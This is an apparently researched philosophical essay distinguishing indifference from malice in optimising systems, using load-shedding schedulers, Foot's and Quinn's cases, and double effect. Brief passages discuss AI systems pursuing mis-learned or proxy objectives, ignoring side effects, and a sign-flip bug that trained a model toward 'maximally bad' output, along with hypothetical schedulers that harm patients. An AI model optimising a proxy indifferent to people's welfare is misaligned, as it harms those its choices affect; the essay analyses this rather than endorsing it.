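# Amoral and immoral action by optimising systems: telling indifference from malice in the allocation of resources

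## What amoral, immoral and optimising mean

An optimising system is anything that chooses whichever available option scores highest on some objective. Examples include a program that routes ambulances, a firm that maximises profit and an agency that tries to shorten its waiting lists. Such a system can harm people because it gives their welfare no weight, because harming them helps it achieve something else, or because harming them is its objective. People ordinarily reserve the word "malice" for harm that someone wants for its own sake, and speak of indifference when the victims' welfare played no part in the choice. Philosophers, economists, lawyers and computer scientists each have their own terms for these distinctions, and the terms do not correspond exactly.

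Suppose a cold spell leaves a city with ten spare megawatts of power. A factory could use all ten. A clinic needs one, to run its ventilators and keep its medicines cold. The scheduling program gives all ten to the factory, and patients die. The allocation alone doesn't show whether the program is indifferent to the patients or malicious. To find out, we would need to know whether the program's data identify the clinic as a clinic, whether the program forecasts what an outage does to patients, whether those forecasts change any option's score, and whether any score goes up because patients suffer. We would also need to know who wrote the scoring rule, and why.

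*Distributed Priority-Based Load Shedding over Time-Varying Communication Networks* (Aghajan, Jimenez-Aparicio and colleagues, 2024) presents one such program for load shedding, which means cutting off some customers so that the rest of the grid stays up. The basic problem is to find the set of loads (customers, or groups of customers, that an operator can switch off) with the smallest total that still covers the power shortfall. Only the size of each load matters. Suppose the loads are 1, 2, 2 and 3 units, as in one of the paper's worked examples, and the shortfall is 3. The program can cut the 3-unit load, or the 1-unit load together with either of the 2-unit loads. All three choices total 3, so they tie. If the 3-unit load is a hospital, whatever breaks the tie determines whether the hospital loses power.

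Aghajan and colleagues then give each load a criticality value between 0 and 1 and require that no load lose power while a less critical one keeps it. The 3-unit load has the highest criticality in their example, so this rule forbids cutting it alone.

### Objectives and proxies

An objective is the quantity that a system tries to raise. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a stricter definition of an optimiser for software than the broad one above. Under the stricter definition, a program must search internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function that it explicitly contains. The paper's counterexample is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but does no searching, because its designer did that. Whether something is an optimiser therefore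 depends on its internal structure, and its outward behaviour can mislead. Even a brick behaves as if it were maximising something, if only the trivial aim of doing whatever it does. The broad definition also requires a search, but the search need not happen in software, so a board that compares four plans by forecast profit and picks the best one is optimising too.

A learning system can pursue a different objective from the one its designers trained it on. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to head for doors or to head for red things. Either way, it would behave the same in those mazes. The two goals would lead to different behaviour only in a maze with blue doors and a red object that is not a door.

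Designers also rarely write down everything they care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model this as a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only J of them, where J < L. The robot's objective is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers care about. For example, megawatts delivered to paying customers would be a proxy for what a city wants from its electricity.

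An optimiser has no reason to protect an attribute that its proxy leaves out, even if somebody cared about it. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) write in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that an objective that ignores part of the environment "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. Their example is a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, since even a tiny advantage for the task would make that the better option.

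### Indifference and malice as weights

Economists have a compact way to write this down. In Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, the simplest kind of player maximises

own payoff + a × the other player's payoff,

where a lies between −1 and 1. A player with a positive a is altruistic, one with a = 0 is selfish, and one with a negative a is spiteful. Indifference, on this scheme, is a weight of zero on another's welfare. Malice is a negative weight: the other's loss counts as a gain in itself, whether or not it leads to anything else.

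Suppose a megawatt does the clinic's patients ten times as much good as it does the factory, and the scheduler multiplies the patients' gain by a weight, a, before adding it to the factory's gain. The scheduler will send the clinic its megawatt only if a is above 0.1. Any lower weight, from mild concern (say 0.05) through zero to spite, gives the factory all ten megawatts and the clinic none, because the scarcity is binding, meaning that each unit given to one use has to come from another.

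### Intention, and four kinds of harm

A weight measures how much a harm counts in a choice, but not what part the harm plays in the plan. The standard terms for that come from Bentham (1789), in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. A consequence is directly intentional when the prospect of producing it was one of the causes that led the person to act. It is obliquely intentional when the person foresaw it as likely, but that prospect was not among those causes. Bentham adds that a person may want a directly intended result ultimately, for itself, or only mediately, because it leads to something else. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, uses the terms "direct" and "oblique" intention to discuss the doctrine that one may sometimes bring about by oblique intention what one may not directly intend.

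Bentham uses the example of William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot dead on a stag hunt. Bentham keeps the act and its result the same and varies Tyrrel's state of mind. Tyrrel might never have thought of the king's death. He might have seen the stag and the king going the same way, thought he was equally likely to hit either, and shot anyway. He might have killed the king to rob his body. Or he might have hated the king and wanted only to destroy him. These versions match four kinds of harm that an optimising system can do.

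| Kind of harm | Definition | A rationing example | In Bentham's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepresented harm | Harm that the system does not model at all | The program's data on the clinic consist of a meter number and a one-megawatt load. | Unintentional |
| Disregarded side effect | Harm that the system foresees but gives no weight | The program forecasts deaths at the clinic, and its score counts only factory output. | Obliquely intentional |
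| Harm as a means | Harm that the system brings about because it serves a further goal | Deaths at the clinic frighten other customers into paying extra for a guaranteed supply, and the program's score counts that income. | Directly but only mediately intentional |
| Malice | Harm that the system seeks for its own sake | The program's score rises with every death, and it would waste a megawatt sooner than send it to the clinic. | Directly and ultimately intentional |

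A real case of unrepresented harm occurred in Texas during the freeze of February 2021, when transmission operators cut off customers to keep the grid from failing. *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), the preliminary findings of the US federal energy regulator, FERC, reports that most of the natural gas production and processing facilities surveyed were not identified as critical load and had no other protection from the cuts. The cuts therefore contributed to the fall in gas production when power stations needed the gas. FERC could not tell how much they contributed, partly because the weather was also causing outages.

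A harm can be unrepresented, rather than a disregarded side effect, even when the system represents the event that causes it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) points out that a robot may observe a scratch it has made on a wall without having any information that scratches are undesirable. The paper also describes a self-driving car that drives fast through puddles because that saves time and its model doesn't account for how unwelcome the splash is to pedestrians. Similarly, a program could predict the clinic's outage to the minute but contain no information about what outages do to people on ventilators. The deaths would then be an unrepresented harm.

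Oblique intention also covers more than disregard. Someone can foresee a harm, give it full weight and still go ahead because the alternative is worse, as Foot's doctors do when they withhold a scarce drug from one patient to save five. Bentham's careless Tyrrel, by contrast, took an even chance of hitting the king without knowing that he would. Consciously taking an unjustified risk of harming others is recklessness, and a person can be reckless whether or not they firmly expect the harm to follow.

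The kinds can also overlap. Bentham allows that a person may directly intend a result and also be moved by some other prospect, so an official who hates the clinic and also profits from its closure fits two rows of the table.

### Two senses of "amoral"

A system is amoral if moral considerations do not guide it. *Joseph Raz on the Problem of the Amoralist* (Edward, 2013) sets out the philosopher's view that a person can be an amoralist either without understanding what it is to be moral, or while apparently understanding it but seeing no reason to be moral. A thermostat is amoral in the first sense, because it has only a set point and a switch and cannot respond to moral reasons. An engineer who fully understands that the patients matter, but is unmoved, is amoral in the second sense.

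PhilPapers, an index of philosophical work, defines an amoralist as someone who can judge that an act is morally obligatory for them without being moved at all to do it. Philosophers dispute whether such a person is possible. If so, this is a serious difficulty for internalism, the view that moral judgements carry some motivation. For machines, a prior question is whether they can grasp moral reasons at all.

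"Immoral" is a verdict on an act, while "amoral" describes what guided the choice. Lander University's *Ethical Terms*, a page for ethics students, defines an immoral action as one that violates a moral rule or code, an amoral action as one that shows indifference to such rules, and a nonmoral action as one to which moral categories do not apply, such as choosing a sock colour. Dictionaries often treat "amoral" and "nonmoral" as synonyms. On Lander's definitions, an action can be both amoral and immoral. Someone who lies without a thought for the rules acts amorally, and if the society's code forbids the lie, the act is also immoral. In the same way, cutting off the clinic could be both.

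A system can be malicious, in the sense of putting a negative weight on someone's welfare, and still be as amoral as a thermostat. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a bug at OpenAI that flipped the sign of the reward used to train a language model. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty term, so training still kept the model close to natural language while pushing it towards negative sentiment. The output was fluent and, in the researchers' words, "maximally bad". This was not malice in the strict sense, because the reward concerned the quality of text and not anybody's welfare. If a bug flipped the sign of the weight that a scheduler puts on patients' welfare, the result would be malice in the strict sense, even though no one wished the patients harm and the program understood nothing about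 morality.

### Where the malice lies

When an allocation comes from malice, the malice may be the system's, its designer's or its operator's. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a study of routes to catastrophe, similarly distinguishes harm caused by a system's own decisions from harm caused by a user who gives a bad objective to a system that works as intended. It adds harm by organisations, which can occur without any malicious individual because choices that look reasonable in each department combine badly.

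According to Aghajan and colleagues, setting the criticality values used in load shedding requires collaboration among local authorities, energy utilities and system operators. An official with a grudge could enter 0 for the clinic, which would put it among the first to lose power, and a tired clerk could enter the same value by mistake. The program would treat the clinic identically in both cases, and no one could tell from its code whether the 0 was entered out of malice or by mistake. A designer who wanted the patients dead could also leave them out of the model to bring that about. The designer would then directly intend deaths that the program does not represent.

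### Three questions

Arguments about indifferent and malicious systems often treat three questions as one. One is whether the kinds of harm differ in fact. This concerns what is inside the system or the person, namely the forecasts, the weights and the links in Bentham's chain. Tyrrel had a particular state of mind when he shot, whether or not anyone could later prove what it was.

Whether an observer can tell the kinds apart can depend on the situation. In the ultimatum game, one player demands a share of $10 and the other either accepts the rest or rejects the deal, in which case both get nothing. Suppose the demand is $8. In the simplest version of Levine's model, accepting is worth 2 + 8a to the second player and rejecting is worth 0, so the player rejects only if the weight a is below −0.25. A selfish player would take the $2. Rejection therefore suggests a negative weight, and in the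 experiments players frequently rejected ungenerous demands. It need not indicate a fixed wish to harm, because Levine found that the data fit better if players' weights also depend on how spiteful they believe their opponent to be. In a market game from the same set of experiments, by contrast, players had little opportunity to move money to or from one another, and Levine showed that there are equilibria in which the weight makes no difference to behaviour.

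The difference may matter for deciding whether an agent is to blame, whether an act is permissible, or what to build or forbid for protection, but an answer for one need not carry over to the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, even that doctrine does not claim that a harm is permissible merely because the agent foresaw it without intending it. Whether someone who simply does not care deserves blame is a separate dispute. A court deciding whom to punish for the deaths at the clinic, a regulator deciding whether the scheduler may go on running, and a clinic manager deciding whether to buy a generator may each need different facts.

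## Foot's poisoned oil and scarce drug

The doctrine of double effect is the best-known attempt to make the permissibility of causing a harm depend on whether the agent aims at it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. Aquinas observed that one act can both save the defender's life and kill the attacker, and that the defender may intend only to save their own life. He added that a defender who uses more violence than necessary acts unlawfully.

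Catholic writers later turned this into a list of conditions. In Joseph Mangan's version of 1949, a person may do something that they foresee will have a good effect and a bad one if

1. the act is in itself good or at least indifferent;
2. the person intends the good effect and not the bad one;
3. the bad effect is not the means of producing the good one;
4. there is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

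The fourth condition, proportionality, usually requires the benefit to be large enough to offset the harm. Michael Walzer argued in 1977 for a further duty to minimise the harm, even if that means accepting extra risk or giving up some of the benefit. On his view, a pilot who bombs a munitions factory, knowing that nearby residents will die, acts wrongly if he could have spared some of them by flying lower at moderate risk to himself. Traditional Catholic versions absolutely forbid intentionally killing an innocent person. On a looser, secular version, a reason good enough to justify a harm as a side effect may not justify the same harm as a means.

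An indifferent system can meet the first three conditions without taking the harm into account. When the scheduling program gives all ten megawatts to the factory, sending power to a customer is harmless in itself, the program doesn't aim at the deaths in the clinic, and those deaths don't help the factory. But proportionality and the duty to minimise harm require someone to weigh the deaths. A program whose score leaves out the patients can meet these requirements only by luck. Here it fails, because giving nine megawatts to the factory and one to the clinic would have kept the patients alive.

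### The merchants and the gravediggers

Foot uses a pair of cases to show how little the doctrine excuses. In one, which she says really happened, merchants sell cooking oil that they know to be poisonous and kill a number of innocent people. In the other, unemployed gravediggers sell the same oil, or perhaps secretly give it away, to create orders for graves. The gravediggers directly intend the deaths as a means of getting work. The merchants could say that nobody's death was part of their plan, since the deaths were a side effect they disregarded. Neither group acts from malice, since even the gravediggers would be just as content if enough people in the town died of old age.

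Foot holds that both groups are murderers, in morality as in law. (Some American criminal codes likewise count a killing as murder if it shows extreme indifference to human life.) Supporters of the doctrine can agree, and can even call the two groups equally wicked. They need only claim that aiming at a harm sometimes affects whether an act is permissible. Aiming makes no difference here because earning a living is far too slight a reason for killing customers, directly or obliquely. The merchants therefore fail Mangan's fourth condition, although they meet the second and third.

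The merchants and the gravediggers may also differ less in their attitudes than in their trades. Suppose both give the customers' lives zero weight. A merchant who then bought a share in an undertaker's business would have the gravediggers' reason to want the deaths, but he would care no less about his customers than before.

Di Nucci, in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, raises a similar doubt about the doctrine's standard illustration. Terror Bomber bombs a school to kill the children and so demoralise the enemy. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions plant, knowing that this will also destroy the school next door. Di Nucci asks what each pilot believes would weaken the enemy. If only Terror Bomber thinks that killing children would do it, we can't rule out that Strategic Bomber would also have set out to kill them if she had thought so. If both pilots think that either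 method would work, Terror Bomber chose to kill children although she believed that destroying the plant would do just as well. That choice is wrong on any view, and Di Nucci argues that it explains the moral difference without the doctrine. If Terror Bomber saw that one method was morally far worse and didn't care, her indifference would be a serious failing. Di Nucci also tested whether people share the intuition that the two pilots differ morally, and reports finding no evidence that they do.

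The usual version of the story answers part of this, because its Strategic Bomber has worried a great deal about the children and decided that the military gain outweighs their deaths. Someone like that might well refuse to use the deaths as a means. An optimising system that gives the children no weight would not refuse. It will treat their deaths as a side effect while it forecasts that they are useless, and as a means once it forecasts that they are the most useful option.

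### The drug, the gas and the beggar

Foot explains that the doctrine appeals because it distinguishes between cases in which the numbers of lives lost and saved are the same. A doctor is about to give one patient the whole supply of a scarce drug when five others arrive, each of whom needs only a fifth of it. Foot thinks we would let the one die. Yet we would not kill a man to make a serum from his body, even if the serum saved several people. Supporters of the doctrine can explain the difference by saying that someone who kills for the serum aims at a death, while the doctor who withholds the drug does not.

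Foot's alternative explanation is that negative duties, which require us not to injure people, are generally stricter than positive duties, which require us to help them. The doctor with the drug is choosing whom to help and may save the greater number, whereas someone who kills a person to make the serum injures one person in order to help others.

Both explanations fit those two cases, so Foot looks for a case where they lead to different judgements. Five patients in a hospital will die without a certain gas, but making it releases lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom nobody can move. The sixth patient's death is a side effect, like the death of the patient who needed the whole dose, and again five people live and one dies. If the direct/oblique distinction explained our judgements, making the gas would be as acceptable as sharing out the drug. Foot thinks the cases surely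 differ, and adds that the dead patient's relatives would presumably win if they sued. Making the gas injures the sixth patient, whereas sharing out the drug only fails to aid the patient who needed all of it. She concludes that whether a death is directly or obliquely intended has "only a quite subsidiary role" in these judgements, and that it matters much more whether we are avoiding injury or bringing aid.

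The gas case is a difficulty for Mangan's list because it seems to meet the list's conditions. A defender would have to argue that saving five lives is not a proportionate reason for poisoning one person, or that releasing the fumes is bad in itself. The looser version of the doctrine survives more easily, because someone can hold both that injuring is harder to justify than not aiding and that harm as a means is harder to justify than harm as a side effect.

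Foot's example of a beggar gives some support to keeping both distinctions. We think of giving him food, then decide not to because medical researchers need bodies. An onlooker would see only a person walking past. Since we only withhold food, Foot's division would seem to make this a question of positive duty. She suggests instead that we see it as a breach of a negative duty, and she grants that our aiming at his death seems relevant. But if the aim determines which duty applies, intention still matters within the distinction that was supposed to replace it. Foot also allows that the fact of using someone may sometimes settle what we decide to do, and Warren Quinn later rebuilt the doctrine around this idea.

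### When withdrawing a resource counts as doing harm

The line between injuring and not aiding is hard to draw when people already have the resource. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Foot in her later papers counts starting a harmful sequence, or keeping it going, as doing harm. She counts removing a barrier to the sequence, or failing to stop it, as allowing harm. Electricity for a ventilator is a barrier to death, so on this account an operator who switches it off allows the patient to die. Calling this allowing harm may sound acceptable when the operator faces a shortage, but the same label sounds wrong for an enemy who pulls away the net a firefighter has put under someone falling from a burning building.

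Jeff McMahan's proposal separates these two. Removing a barrier counts as merely allowing harm only if the agent provided the barrier, and the barrier either needs the agent's further help to stay in place or is not yet working. By this standard, a utility that stops supplying the clinic allows the deaths, because it provided the power and the supply depended on its continuing to generate it. If the utility sent a crew to take away the clinic's own generator, it would be doing harm.

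Believing that someone is malicious can distort our judgement of whether they killed a person or let them die. Samuel Rickless argues that the enemy seems to kill the falling person only because we are reacting to his malice. If a passer-by moved the same net to catch five other people, Rickless thinks, we would say that the passer-by let one person die. Cushman and colleagues also concluded from experiments in 2008 that moral appraisals affect whether people classify behaviour as doing or allowing. It would therefore be risky to argue that a scheduler must be malicious because it killed the patients rather than let them die, since "killed" may seem the right word because we already suspect malice.

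### The driver and the judge

Foot's most useful remark for telling the kinds of harm apart is about another pair of cases. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from a narrow track where five men are working onto another where there is one. A judge faces rioters who hold five hostages and demand a culprit for a crime, and he can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one man, but are appalled by the execution. Foot's explanation is that the driver must injure somebody and should do the least injury possible, while the judge would be injuring one man to bring aid to others.

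Judith Jarvis Thomson challenged this explanation by replacing the driver with a bystander at a switch. The bystander must choose between killing one person and letting five die, yet turning the tram still seems permissible to many people. Thomson later decided that it is not, arguing that few of us would turn the tram onto ourselves, so we are not entitled to turn it onto a stranger. Frances Kamm points out that the distinction between doing and allowing must still matter, because if there were five people on each track, the bystander clearly ought to leave the switch alone.

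Foot observes that in real life the man on the track might find a foothold at the side of the tunnel and survive. The driver would not then kill him with a crowbar. But the judge needs the innocent man dead. If the man "proves hard to hang", the judge has to make sure he dies another way.

This suggests a prediction about persistence. If a harm is only a side effect, an agent has no reason to bring it about again when it fails to happen. An agent that needs the harm, or wants it for itself, does have a reason. The same approach works for the poisoned oil, with a third seller who simply hates the customers:

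| What changes | Merchants | Gravediggers | Seller who hates the customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor gives every customer a free antidote. | They go on selling oil. | They look for another way to cause deaths. | The seller looks for another way to cause deaths. |
| The town hires every gravedigger to move an old cemetery. | They go on selling oil. | They stop, because they have work. | The seller carries on. |
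| Harmless oil becomes available at the same cost and price. | They have no reason to prefer either oil. | They keep to the poisoned oil. | The seller keeps to the poisoned oil. |

The antidote corresponds to Foot's foothold. It distinguishes the merchants from both the gravediggers and the seller who hates the customers, since only the latter two would need to try again if the customers survived. The work at the cemetery then distinguishes the gravediggers from the hateful seller, because it gives the gravediggers what they wanted the deaths for. The harmless oil shows how bad plain indifference can be, since merchants who give the customers no weight might go on selling poison even when they could stop at no cost to themselves.

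Any such test has to offer the victims a rescue that takes no resources from the agent. Suppose the clinic finds another connection to the grid and draws its megawatt again. The scheduler will cut it off again, but only because the factory can use the megawatt. Now suppose a charity lends the clinic a diesel generator. A scheduler that counts only factory output has no reason to interfere, but one whose score rises with deaths does.

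If the scheduler leaves the generator alone, that is weaker evidence. It may control only the switches on the grid, in which case it couldn't do anything about the generator no matter how much its score depended on deaths. Similarly, the judge might give up because the rioters had gone home.

Foot thinks this difference between driver and judge matters a great deal in an uncertain world, but she does not use it to defend the doctrine. Persistence makes a harm more certain, she argues, and certainty already counts when we weigh good against evil. Suppose the man on the track has one chance in five of escaping. Steering towards him then causes 0.8 deaths on average, while a judge who makes sure of his victim causes one. Someone who cared only about the expected number of deaths would take account of that gap without caring what anyone aimed at. Foot is asking whether aiming at a harm matters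 in itself, so the comparison has to hold the odds equal. She adds that in medicine an outcome is sometimes so certain that it would be a quibble to call it probable.

Persistence is also weaker evidence when death is certain. If every patient who loses power dies at once, there are no survivors for the scheduler to pursue or ignore, so a scheduler that has the deaths as a goal behaves exactly like one that disregards them.

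### Anscombe's question

Foot treated the scarce drug as an easy case, but Elizabeth Anscombe disputes this in her reply, *Who is Wronged?* (1967). Anscombe sees nothing wrong with giving the single patient the whole dose, and she asks which of the other five could complain. All six could complain if the doctor left the drug unused, because it was there to meet a need. But if the doctor gives it to someone who needs all of it, the other five can't say that it was wasted or that the doctor owed it to them.

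Anscombe gives the example of a boat that goes to save one person on a rock while a larger group waits on another. The rescuer does not wrong the group unless it was owed help or the preference showed "some ignoble contempt". A rescuer who picks the rich over the poor out of ill regard for the poor acts badly. Anscombe accepts that saving more people is a good reason for a choice, but denies that a rescuer acts badly by not choosing for that reason.

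Taurek, in *Should the Numbers Count*, uses the same drug example and also rejects the claim that we ought to save the greater number. The teaching notes *Taurek's Three Arguments* reconstruct one of his arguments, in which the single patient is David, whom we know and like. Most people think that we may give David the drug, although we have no duty to. But if merely liking somebody can cancel a duty to save five strangers, there can't have been much of a duty. Parfit (1979) discusses a case that points the other way. Saving either one stranger or five would demand a heroic sacrifice, so nobody could criticise me for doing neither. In Parfit's view, it doesn't follow that nobody could criticise me for making the sacrifice and then saving the one for no reason. So a choice might be bad even if no particular person can claim that it wronged them. Munoz-Dardé (2004), in *The Distribution of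 Numbers and the Comprehensiveness of Reasons*, treats social policy as a further question, to which numbers may somehow be relevant even if individuals have no obvious duty to save more people.

If a program with no attitudes allocates the drug, it can't feel contempt for anyone. So if contempt has to be an attitude of whoever makes the choice, the program wouldn't wrong anyone through contempt even if it sent every dose to rich patients. The contempt could instead lie with an official who wrote the program's rule to exclude the poor, but not with one who chose a convenient measure without noticing that the poor would score badly on it.

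Anscombe's other grounds for complaint don't depend on attitudes. A public hospital arguably owes all its patients equal consideration, and a rule that ignored poor patients would deny them that. Waste is another such ground. A scheduler that left a megawatt unused instead of sending it to the clinic would wrong the patients in Anscombe's sense, whether the cause was a negative weight on their welfare or a software fault.

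For the gas, the corresponding question is whether a machine can breach a duty not to injure. Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem*, reports an argument by Talbot, Jenkins and Purves that autonomous machines are closer to natural disasters than to agents, because they lack the conscious beliefs and desires that acting for a reason requires. Christian List disagrees, holding that driverless cars have beliefs and desires and that designers could make them morally responsible. Woollard argues that the constraint on doing harm can apply even if List is wrong, because part of its basis is that people's bodies belong to them, which is true whether a person or a machine injures them. She thinks we may legitimately extend the constraint to driverless cars, although how it applies will depend partly on conventions that nobody has settled yet. If the same reasoning covers hospital machinery, a patient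 poisoned by an automated gas plant has a complaint that doesn't depend on whether the plant had desires. A patient who goes without the drug can't make that complaint, because nothing has injured them.

Anscombe ends by noting that someone who does one thing for a reason need not have any special reason for doing it rather than something else. The person in the boat can set off towards the first rock they see. An optimising system can't choose this way, because it compares its options. Unless there was a tie, it passed over patients because their option scored lower, and whoever inspects the program can ask how much their lives counted in that score.

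## Quinn's two ways of leaving patients untreated

Foot's drug and gas cases differ in whether anyone injures a patient. The American philosopher Warren Quinn looked for cases in which everybody merely withholds help, yet the agents' aims still seem to matter. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) defends a version of double effect and tests it on two hospital cases. In each, a hospital faces a new, life-threatening disease and lacks the resources both to investigate it and to treat everybody properly.

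*Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (2010), a blog summary of Quinn's paper of the same title, describes two examples. In Direction of Resources, doctors treat the patients who are easiest to cure and leave the stubborn cases untreated. In Guinea Pig, doctors leave the stubborn cases untreated to learn more about the disease, and they reasonably expect to do as much good in the long term. The untreated patients in both examples neither know about the decision nor consent to it.

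Suppose the same ten people go untreated under either plan, and each plan is expected to save forty lives in the long run. A program that ranked plans by expected lives saved would score the two equally. Quinn expects us to find Guinea Pig harder to defend, and the difference between injuring people and not aiding them can't explain why.

### Direct and indirect agency

It is hard to distinguish the two groups of doctors by saying that those in Guinea Pig intend a harm that those in Direction of Resources merely foresee. The doctors in Direction of Resources leave the stubborn cases untreated in order to save their resources for patients who are easier to treat, so they too leave patients untreated intentionally. And the Guinea Pig doctors need not want anyone to suffer. They need the disease to run its course where they can watch it, but their study could still succeed if the patients somehow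 felt well throughout.

Quinn therefore asks what part the victims play in the plan. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, quote his definition, which makes harmful agency direct when

1. the agent deliberately involves the victims in something;
2. the agent does this to further some purpose;
3. the victims' involvement is precisely what furthers that purpose;
4. harm comes to the victims at least partly from their involvement.

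Harmful agency is indirect if the agent intends nothing of this kind for the victims, or if what the agent intends for them does not contribute to the harm.

Guinea Pig meets all four conditions. The doctors observe the stubborn cases without treating them, they do so to gain knowledge, the knowledge comes from those patients' illness, and the patients get worse because they are untreated. Direction of Resources fails the third condition, because the drugs cure the other patients whether or not the stubborn cases exist. If ambulances had taken every stubborn case to another city that morning, the doctors in Direction of Resources would have given the same drugs to the same people, while the doctors in Guinea Pig could not have done their study.

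Quinn holds that direct agency needs a stronger justification than equally harmful indirect agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this doesn't rule out harmful direct agency entirely, so Guinea Pig might be permissible if it were expected to save many more lives than Direction of Resources.

Quinn also applies the doctrine only to acts that would violate somebody's rights whatever the agent intended. Without that limit, the doctrine would count against calling people for jury service, as McMahan (1994) points out in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*. A court deliberately involves jurors in a trial because it needs them there, and the court takes away some of their liberty by doing so.

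### Exploitation and elimination

Quinn uses an example from obstetrics to distinguish the two forms of direct agency. A woman in labour will die unless a doctor crushes the head of the fetus. The doctor gains nothing from the fetus, which is in the way. Quinn treats this as harmful elimination. In harmful exploitation, the agent gets some use out of the victim, as the Guinea Pig doctors do with their patients.

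Rationing can also be a way of eliminating people. An authority that controls a region's only grain store could send no grain to one village for any of the reasons in the table.

| Why the authority withholds the grain | Kind of agency | If the villagers had all emigrated a year earlier | If a charity offers to feed the villagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grain will feed more people in another district. | Indirect | It sends the grain to the same district. | It has no reason to object. |
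| The villagers occupy land that it wants for settlers. | Direct (elimination) | It already has the land. | It has a reason to turn the charity away. |
| Hungry villagers will work in its mines for almost nothing. | Direct (exploitation) | It has to find other workers. | It has a reason to turn the charity away. |

The charity's offer works like the free antidote for Foot's poisoned customers. We can then tell elimination from exploitation by asking what would have happened without the villagers. An authority that wants their land would be glad to find them gone, but one that wants their labour would not. Neither needs to bear them malice, whereas somebody who hated the villagers might be sorry that they had got away.

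Quinn applies similar reasoning to a pursuer who drives through hostages to reach a criminal. He suggests that the pursuer doesn't directly intend to harm the hostages, since the pursuer would drive the same way if they weren't there. This isn't true of the authority that wants the land, which withholds the grain because the villagers are there.

### Is it worse to be used than ignored?

According to Quinn, direct agency involves a "morally offensive presumption that the victim is available for one's purposes". He describes his defence as vaguely Kantian, after Immanuel Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and never merely as means. If someone can serve a goal only by losing something their rights protect, such as their life or freedom, they should normally do so only voluntarily. This duty of respect goes beyond giving people's interests enough weight. On Quinn's view, someone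 harmed indirectly may complain that they counted for too little, and a victim of direct agency can also complain that somebody used them.

The rationale fits exploitation better than elimination. The authority that wants the land regards the villagers as an obstacle, not as available for its use. If they are going to starve, they have little reason to prefer being regarded this way, since an authority that needed miners would at least have a reason to keep some of them alive.

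"Ignored" can also mean either having no role in a plan or being given no weight in the decision. The stubborn cases in Direction of Resources have no role in the doctors' plan, but the doctors may have thought hard about them and given their lives full weight. The power scheduler that sends everything to the factory has no role for the clinic's patients and gives them no weight either. The doctors in Guinea Pig might agonise over their patients or might not care about them at all. A fair comparison of Direction of Resources with Guinea Pig has to keep the doctors' level of concern the same.

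If both sets of doctors care fully, the Guinea Pig patients do seem to have an extra complaint, because the doctors could have asked for volunteers and didn't. Fischer and his co-authors reply that a lack of consent counts equally on both sides, because the patients in Direction of Resources never agreed to go without treatment either. Both groups then have a complaint about consent, but the complaints may not be equally strong. Hospitals need each participant's consent for research, but they couldn't ration treatment if every patient had to agree.

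If the agent doesn't care about the victims, it is harder to see why harming them is any better when the harm is of no use to the agent. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, discusses two arsonists from the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff's argument against the doctrine. Alan takes money to burn down a building, knowing that someone inside will die. Bobby takes money to kill the person inside, and does it by burning down the building. Both regret the death but care more about the money. Moschella defends double effect but accepts that Alan and Bobby are equally culpable, and adds that callous disregard for side effects may be as bad as intentional harm, or worse.

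The Tuskegee syphilis study was a real case that resembled Guinea Pig. For forty years, until 1972, the US Public Health Service followed Black men with syphilis at Tuskegee, Alabama, without giving them proper treatment, and it wanted their bodies for autopsy. The study continued long after penicillin had become the standard cure. Once penicillin was plentiful, scarcity gave doctors no reason to withhold it from these men, but the study did, because treatment would have ended the observations of untreated syphilis.

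### Bennett's bomber and the problem of closeness

Because of an argument by Jonathan Bennett, Quinn wanted to avoid saying that direct agents intend harm. A terror bomber only needs the civilians to seem dead until the war ends. If they miraculously came back to life afterwards, the plan would still have worked. In McMahan's version, which needs no miracle, the civilians hide in deep shelters and the enemy government surrenders because it believes they are dead. So if people intend only what their plan strictly requires, the terror bomber doesn't intend any deaths.

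Very few plans strictly require that anyone die. In Foot's example, a fat man stuck in the exit of a cave traps a party of cavers as flood water rises. They have a stick of dynamite, and might claim that they intend only to blow him out of the cave, or into small pieces, and merely foresee his death. Foot thinks accepting this claim would make the doctrine ridiculous. Its supporters usually reply that the death is so close to what the cavers intend that it counts as part of their aim. They must then say how close is close enough, which Foot expects them to find difficult.

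A generous standard of closeness creates a problem for self-defence. McMahan imagines someone whose only defence against a potentially lethal attack is to fire a flame-thrower at the attacker from close range. Followers of Aquinas want to say that the defender intends to stop the attacker and only foresees the death. But if killing civilians is so close to making them look dead that the bomber counts as intending their deaths, then burning the attacker to death may be so close to stopping him that the defender counts as intending his death too.

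Moschella keeps the narrow view of intention and holds that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade intends to absorb the shrapnel, not to die. That sounds right for a hero, but Shelly Kagan argues that if someone shoved another soldier onto the grenade, we would certainly say the shover intends the harm as a means, and that we should then say the same of the hero.

Supporters of double effect are still working on the problem. Stuchlik (2021) tries to answer it in *The Closeness Problem*, but *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* combines two versions of the objection into a dilemma and argues that nobody has solved it.

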